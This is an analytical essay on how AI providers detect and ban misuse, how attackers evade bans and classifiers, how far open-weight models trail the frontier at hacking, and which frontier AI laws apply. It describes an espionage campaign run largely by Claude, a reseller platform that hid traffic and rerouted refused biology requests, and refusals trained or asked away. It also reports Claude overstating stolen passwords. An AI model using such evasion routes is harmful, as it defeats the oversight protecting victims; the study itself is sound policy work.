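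Both companies also find people coming back after a ban and using several models at once. In 2025 OpenAI caught a returning influence operation, probably Russian, using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a wider pattern of people using different models at different stages of an operation. A ban by one company then removes only one of their tools. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet and also blocked new registrations.

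OpenAI's October 2026 report describes the most damaging influence operation the company has disrupted so far. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated the operation's impact 5 on a six-point scale, with evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. But the operators used OpenAI's models mainly to write internal reports, according to a passage from the company quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Banning them from ChatGPT therefore mainly disrupted their internal reporting, and could not by itself close the centre or take down its website.

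OpenAI also banned an Iranian operation that used invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation published for more than a year before OpenAI announced the ban.

Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign with relatively small audiences. But the operations that reached more people had resources besides AI-written text. The Russian centre had real employees, the Iranian operation had access to established publications, and the operations with the widest reach in Anthropic's report were broadcast on state radio and television. Monitoring an AI service does little about these resources.

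The records of a banned account can mislead investigators too. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, internal reports also seem to have exaggerated the campaigns' effectiveness. A company that judged an operation by such reports would overestimate it.

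Repeat offending is most visible in distillation, where OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Anthropic notes that Google has published a threat tracker on distillation.

### What the companies' reports cannot show

The similarity of the two companies' findings is weaker support than it looks, because neither company can count the misuse it failed to notice. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study could be nearly all of the serious cyber misuse on its service or one per cent of it, and the study would look the same.

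Discoveries by outsiders could give a rough estimate of how much monitoring catches. If journalists and other companies independently identified 50 influence operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 20 of them, its monitoring would seem to catch about 40 per cent of such operations. The estimate would be too high if the operations that are easy for journalists to find are also easy for monitors to find. Anthropic publishes no such figure, but it says that some of its cases began with a tip. It found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project alerted it. It found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI reported that banned users had returned to OpenAI's platform.

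The reports also lack a control group. Anthropic judges that the hacktivist it describes, and others like them, did work that would previously have required teams. Measuring how much of this was due to Claude would require comparing them with similar attackers who had no AI, or who had only a freely downloadable model. The second comparison is more relevant to regulation, since monitoring is less useful when attackers have good alternatives.

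No outside auditor has checked how the companies select their cases or judge the harm, but some cases have independent support. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on a method that Russian spies in one of Anthropic's cases used to infect hotel guests' devices. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product much like one that Anthropic later found a customer building. These reports make it more likely that the operations were real, but they don't show how much Claude contributed or how many similar operations Anthropic missed.

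The companies also have an interest in the conclusions. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue that providers need to retain data and offer their strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users, so the cases help it defend the retention rule it introduced in June. But a company gains little by inventing evidence that its product helped spies and missile builders, so its admissions of failure are more credible than its claims of success.

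### What is a ban worth?

The number of bans reveals little about how much harm they prevent. A better measure is how much help a ban denies to the person it removes:

value of a ban = (*a* − *b*) × *t*

Here *a* is the daily help the user gets from the banned service, *b* is the daily help available from the best fallback model, and *t* is the number of days until the user regains access.

Suppose a model saves a hacker ten hours of skilled work a day, and the company bans the hacker's account. If the hacker's fallback saves seven hours a day and the hacker regains access in five days, the ban adds 15 hours of work. If the fallback saves only two hours a day and the hacker needs 60 days to return, the ban adds 480 hours, 32 times as much. The company's statistics count each case as one banned account. If a hacker never returns, the added work accumulates until the hacker finishes the job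 or the fallback catches up with the model.

The formula counts only the help denied after the ban, but sometimes the work is already done by then. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The platform runs on the service's premises with local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the design work but did not stop the surveillance. A group developing missiles in northern Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

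The investigation behind a ban can yield information for warning victims and improving classifiers, even if the banned user soon returns. But if the ban drives the user to an unmonitored service, investigators lose sight of them. Companies sometimes have a reason to keep watching before they act, though the user gets more help each day they wait.

### An espionage campaign cut short

Attackers can do a lot before they are banned, as the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 shows. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At one technology company, Claude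 searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. It disclosed the campaign publicly in November. By then the attackers had stolen data, and the evidence suggests that they had given other teams access to some networks for longer-term spying. Victims have to close any back doors in their own networks, so the warnings may have helped the organisations already breached more than the bans did.

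How much the bans protected the remaining targets depends on what the group did next. Its attack system consisted mainly of freely available hacking tools connected to Claude, and the operators could have connected those tools to another model. Anthropic does not estimate how well that would have worked. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not tell whether the campaign continued elsewhere, and it does not report that the group came back. Monitoring stopped this use of Claude and perhaps delayed the rest of the campaign, but too late to protect the first victims.

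### A reseller that came back

More is known about what happened after the ban in one of the biology cases, because the operator returned to Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

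Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide where the users were, and it used a zero data retention service to hide what they asked. When Claude was going to refuse a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. The developers built the platform using Claude accounts outside the zero-retention service, and investigators probably learned much of what they know from those accounts.

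Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and informed governments and the other affected labs. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through companies that had zero-retention arrangements. The developers also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test to check that requests Claude would normally reject didn't reach it. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

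The ban made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests. The classifier had already blocked every exchange about the grant application, so *a* was close to zero, and the scientists could take the same requests to the competitor. Claude was useful to the platform for software development and editing, but the operator lost it for only a few days, so the ban caused a short delay at most.

The classifier did more than the ban because it continued to block Claude's help with the research it targeted. But it also pushed that research to a competitor's model, so the benefit depends on how much less useful that model was. Anthropic does not name the competitor or compare its model's abilities with Claude's. In the bird flu case, the researcher turned to Anthropic's own weaker models, so the company could see what help they gave and judge how much it mattered. In the reseller case, the competitor's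 safeguards determined how much help the scientists received, and Anthropic could do little beyond sharing what it had found.

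## Which capable models can malicious actors use unwatched?

Someone turned away by every careful provider can still use a capable model in five ways. They can run an open-weight model on their own machine, rent one from a host, find a provider with weak monitoring, steal a closed model's weights, or train a model themselves. These routes differ greatly in cost, and on most of them someone else could still notice some of the activity.

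### Five ways round the monitors

An open-weight model is free to download, but a computer has to hold all of its weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The Beijing company Z.ai makes the GLM series, which includes some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Its smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, or half that if the user compresses them and accepts some loss of quality. Holding them takes five to ten of the largest gaming graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes each and would cost $15,000 to $30,000 in total at an assumed $3,000 a card. A model with about three trillion parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need about 22 H200 data-centre chips at one byte per parameter, which few buyers other than companies, states and rich criminal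 groups could afford.

Because of this difference in size, two sources that seem to disagree about who can use open models can both be right. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.ai, argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power and skill. The blogger jyn claims in *A year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. The barrier to running capable models also falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

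When a user runs a model on a private machine, nobody else sees the requests. The download may leave a record, but so many people download these models that the record hardly narrows the search for malicious users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month.

Users don't have to buy hardware to run an open model. They can rent chips by the hour and load the model, or pay a company that already hosts it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of running models on simulated network attacks. A long run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A fraudster could afford any of these. A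 company that rents out chips knows who pays and how much computing they use, but doesn't normally read what the model writes. A hosting company handles every request, so it could monitor them as Anthropic does. But some hosts promise to store nothing. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, mentions that researchers may use such hosts to keep test questions secret. Criminals can use the same hosts to hide their requests.

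Some developers also host their own models with few restrictions. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. This is evidence of weak refusals but not necessarily of weak monitoring, because a provider can answer a request, log it and close the account later. Outsiders can't easily tell which providers do this. The provider's own government may be able to demand its logs, but a victim abroad will usually struggle to get them.

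A thief who stole a closed model's weights could use a frontier model without the lab's monitoring. This is mainly an option for states, because the thief would have to break into the lab, copy a huge file unnoticed and then run the model on data-centre hardware. The lab's security team has the best chance of noticing the theft. In Anthropic's misuse cases, the thieves took API keys and customers' credentials, which are much easier to steal, but requests made with them still pass through Anthropic's monitoring.

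For anyone who can download a capable model, training one is the most expensive option. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from December 2025. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both assumed figures), the training takes about 3 million chip-hours, or about four months on 1,000 chips. It costs about $6 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity companies could all notice a project of this size. A criminal gang would gain little from training its own model, since it can download GLM-4.7 for free, but a state might still want a model that no foreign company had designed.

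### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually express the capability lag in months. It is the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and the release of an open model that matches it. Using this definition, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on an index of general ability. It scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and we can't infer from the lag when an open model will reach that level.

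In May 2026, Epoch AI used its index, which combines many tests, to estimate that the best open models since January had been four months behind on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the same month, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's general ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which implies a lag of six months.

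Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test, although Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had claimed that the model was better at coding than Opus 4.7.

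To measure hacking ability, AISI gave two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts per task. It also tested them on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on the networks. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and warns against applying any of its figures to abilities other than hacking.

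Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, estimated that the model trailed leading American systems at hacking by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's October estimate for the model is six to seven months.

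| Ability | Open model | Lag | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|---|
| General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb, June 2026 |
| General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months | NIST, in The Straits Times, 2026 |
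| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

### Why an average lag can mislead

A model can match the frontier on one task and be far behind on another, so no single number of months describes its lag. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, where a model must build an attack from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

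Kimi K3's performance varies even within hacking. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On one of AISI's simulated networks, a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

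The danger of a one-in-ten success rate depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A ransomware gang with many poorly protected companies to target can make that many attempts, whereas a spy targeting one well-guarded ministry may get only one before someone notices. Ten trials are also too few to establish the true success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security company Irregular reaches a compatible view from its own tests. It thinks the gap lies less in knowledge of hacking than in reliability over a long operation.

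A developer can also improve one ability quickly without catching up in general. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 had two months earlier, and attributed all the gains to further training. GLM-5.3's results vary widely between tests. Anthropic found that it built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, close to the 14 per cent for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model. In Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

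A malicious actor only needs a model that is good enough for a particular crime, even if better ones exist. Software makers often publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the repair can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The same month, Epoch placed the model more than half a year behind the frontier.

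### Can developers build lasting safeguards into open weights?

Users of an open model can leave off any filter the developer supplies, and can retrain the model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious. Most attackers don't need to do the retraining themselves, because thousands of open text models already have their refusals trained away. Tse and colleagues observe that one person's altered copy can reach a large number of users.

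Malicious actors hardly need to alter some models to misuse them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly described a crime, but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

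Developers can test for the worst case by measuring what a model could do after someone has tampered with it, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well on the test, so help at that level was already available.

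That comparison is reasonable for a single release but less reassuring for a series of them. Each developer can correctly argue that its model adds little to what people can already download, while the models available for download keep getting more capable. Moonshot uses a similar standard, aiming not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but Irregular later found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, and Anthropic bypassed its safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

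The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot instead removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In principle this is a stronger defence, because a user has to teach the model what it lacks rather than remove a refusal. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though an attempt with gpt-oss did not work. They consider hacking harder to filter because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

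Moonshot's figures suggest that filtering has a modest effect. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar unfiltered version 90.5 per cent. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still outperformed the previous Kimi model. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results, and they do not show how much hacking skill a user could restore with further training. GLM-5.3's improvement shows that such training can add a lot, but Z.ai has far more computing power and expertise than most criminals.

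### Which models do attackers choose?

Many attackers use Claude and ChatGPT despite the risk of a ban, which seems odd if adequate models are available without supervision. One possible reason is that the monitored models are better. This is plausible for the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, when the open models that AISI tested were six to ten months behind at hacking. It is less convincing for mid-2026, because almost none of the misuse that Anthropic detected involved its two strongest models, and by June an open model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking.

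Hardware costs would keep most attackers from running a large model themselves, but they could rent an open model for less than they would pay for Claude. Convenience better explains why they would choose Claude. Most of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied misused Claude Code, which is ready to use. Claude is also free for attackers who have stolen API keys.

The way investigators find these cases may also explain much of the pattern. Anthropic can find misuse by searching its own records, but nobody has such records for a private copy of GLM. Suppose 1,000 criminals use monitored services and 2,000 use unwatched models. If providers catch 20 per cent of the first group and investigators trace 1 per cent of the second, the public will hear of 200 cases involving monitored models and 20 involving unwatched ones. Monitored models will then seem ten times as popular with criminals,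 although half as many use them.

Researchers can avoid this bias by starting from the crime rather than the provider's records. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. So criminals use open models on a large scale when those models meet their needs. The same may not hold for hacking, where a weaker model is a greater handicap.

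Evidence from hacking is growing too. In June 2026, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's restrictions (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show interest, but not successful attacks. The following month, Poireault (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek's models to run attacks on Asian organisations.

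Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but the groups may have grown for other reasons, or researchers may have become better at spotting them. The use of DeepSeek also doesn't prove that the attackers were unwatched. The company sells access through its own API as well, and could have seen the hackers' requests if they used it.

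These reports all come from the months when open models were getting closer to the frontier at hacking. That timing fits the idea that attackers move to unwatched models once the models are good enough, but it could also mean that security companies have started looking for their use in attacks.

### Who already has an adequate model?

Premise 3 holds most clearly for crimes that need only ordinary writing or images. Fraudsters, propagandists and people who make abusive images can use open models that are well behind the frontier and cheap to rent, so it makes little difference to them how many months ahead the leading labs are.

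The evidence that malicious actors can use capable models unwatched became much stronger in the summer of 2026 for attacks on poorly defended networks. After Kimi K3 completed one full attack in simulation, AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly protected company systems by itself if someone directs it and provides the initial access. Defenders also find open models good enough for serious work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

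The premise is only partly true for attacks on well-defended targets. An attacker with expertise can correct an open model's mistakes, as the espionage group did with Claude's mistakes, but an unskilled attacker loses much more by giving up a reliable closed model. States differ from both because they can run the largest open models, try to steal closed ones or train their own.

Biology is the most uncertain case, and none of the hacking figures apply to it. The gpt-oss results suggest that open models had much of the relevant knowledge by 2025, and GLM-5.2 provides such information fairly readily. But answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so a high score on such questions doesn't show that a novice could produce a pathogen with the model's help. A novice who needs the very best model can't use it unwatched until an open model catches up. In hacking, catching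 up has recently taken four to seven months.

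## What do frontier rules require, and whom do they bind?

Frontier laws place duties on developers of the largest AI models and hardly any on users. Lawmakers have set the thresholds for coverage by training computation, revenue or both, and these thresholds determine whether the laws cover the developers whose models criminals use.

### The laws in Europe and three American states

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the lowest compute threshold of these laws and the highest fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold that it considers equally capable. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents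 and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since August 2026.

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework for deciding which risks are acceptable, covering at least weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies.

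California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the European figure. Under the assumptions that put GLM-4.7's training cost at about $6 million, a run at California's threshold would cost about $140 million in computing alone, and one at the European threshold about $14 million. The law applies from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

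The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tiers of requirements. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. They must regularly send the state a summary of any risks they have assessed in their internal use of their models.

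The state can fine only these large developers. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train an enormous model and neglect its reporting duties without risking a fine under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), otherwise follows SB 53 closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours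 to report an incident and requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The version passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

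Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their frontier models in these states as well as in the rest of the country.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a scheme under which developers can share their models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

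Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that taking part in the review may become an industry norm. Outsiders would find it hard to judge what the norm involves, because in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the administration to publish the framework.

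On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company promises to have an internal team check its controls, an external auditor or evaluator assess them, and a board committee supervise the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

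The accord's signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A federal statute could also override the state laws. SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but an earlier Trump order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *The Great American AI Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, is a House discussion draft, so it doesn't override any state law.

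| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties also require revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
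| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus an ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
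| Federal executive order | Classified tests of hacking ability | None; developers may offer early access | None | June 2026 |
| White House accord | Signing it | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight (all voluntary) | None | September 2026 |

A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under European rules and up to $1 million under California's. The California fine would be 0.005 per cent of the company's revenue, so the state's main leverage over such a company is probably publicity.

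### No limit on the pace of training

The three state laws do not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. A developer can publish its report on the same day as the model. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's safety and transparency requirements, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework, but even a finding of serious violations would not halt a training run. The EU does not require advance approval either, although the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market.

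The state laws can hold back a release indirectly. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until the model's safeguards pass a certain test. If the developer releases one anyway, the state can fine it for breaking its own rule. But the developer can change the rule as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

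Some proposals would impose limits directly. The FRONTIER Act would license the very largest companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban "superintelligent" systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described the bill as forthcoming on 3 September.

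Whom the pause would bind depends largely on the bill's definitions. Its summary gives no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would argue that current models already qualify. Including easily modified systems could be a particular problem for open-weight developers, since anyone can modify their models.

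Sanders has also proposed a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause the building of new data centres. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, including China. A pause would eventually slow every developer that needs new American data centres, however careful, while an attacker could keep using existing models.

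Warnings that regulation will halt research or drive it abroad apply much more to these proposals than to SB 53. The US measure that interrupted access to a frontier model in 2026 was a set of export controls, not a frontier law, and it led to the two-week withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5.

### Do the rules cover open-weight developers?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from any of the three state laws. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes offering the weights for download. The EU exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless they have systemic risk. The federal order and the accord are voluntary for everyone. Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, have signed the accord.

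None of these laws forbids open release. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so the developer must describe how it guards them against theft but may publish them later. After publication, it may never learn how people use the model. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acknowledged this in her signing memo for the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She explains that if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

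The compute thresholds exclude more open-weight developers than any explicit exemption does. Epoch AI estimates that training Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took less than half the compute of the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the American one. Newer and larger models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have crossed the European threshold. But a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP can still be useful to hackers, and its developer has no duties under the state laws.

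Distillation widens this gap, because copying some of a model's abilities takes far less computation than developing them. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amended act has no such clause, so the developer of a distilled model has duties only if its own training exceeds the compute threshold.

A person who downloads a frontier model and trains away its refusals isn't a frontier developer under SB 53 either. The definition covers only people who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. This is sensible for the many students and small businesses who adapt open models for harmless purposes, but it also leaves people who remove safeguards and republish the result with no duties under the law.

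### Can a state regulate a developer in Beijing?

Foreign developers aren't exempt from these laws. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Z.ai would therefore have duties in New York if it served customers there with a model above the threshold. It might avoid the heavier duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because that is a lot for a young AI company. Alibaba, which also publishes models, has far more revenue than that.

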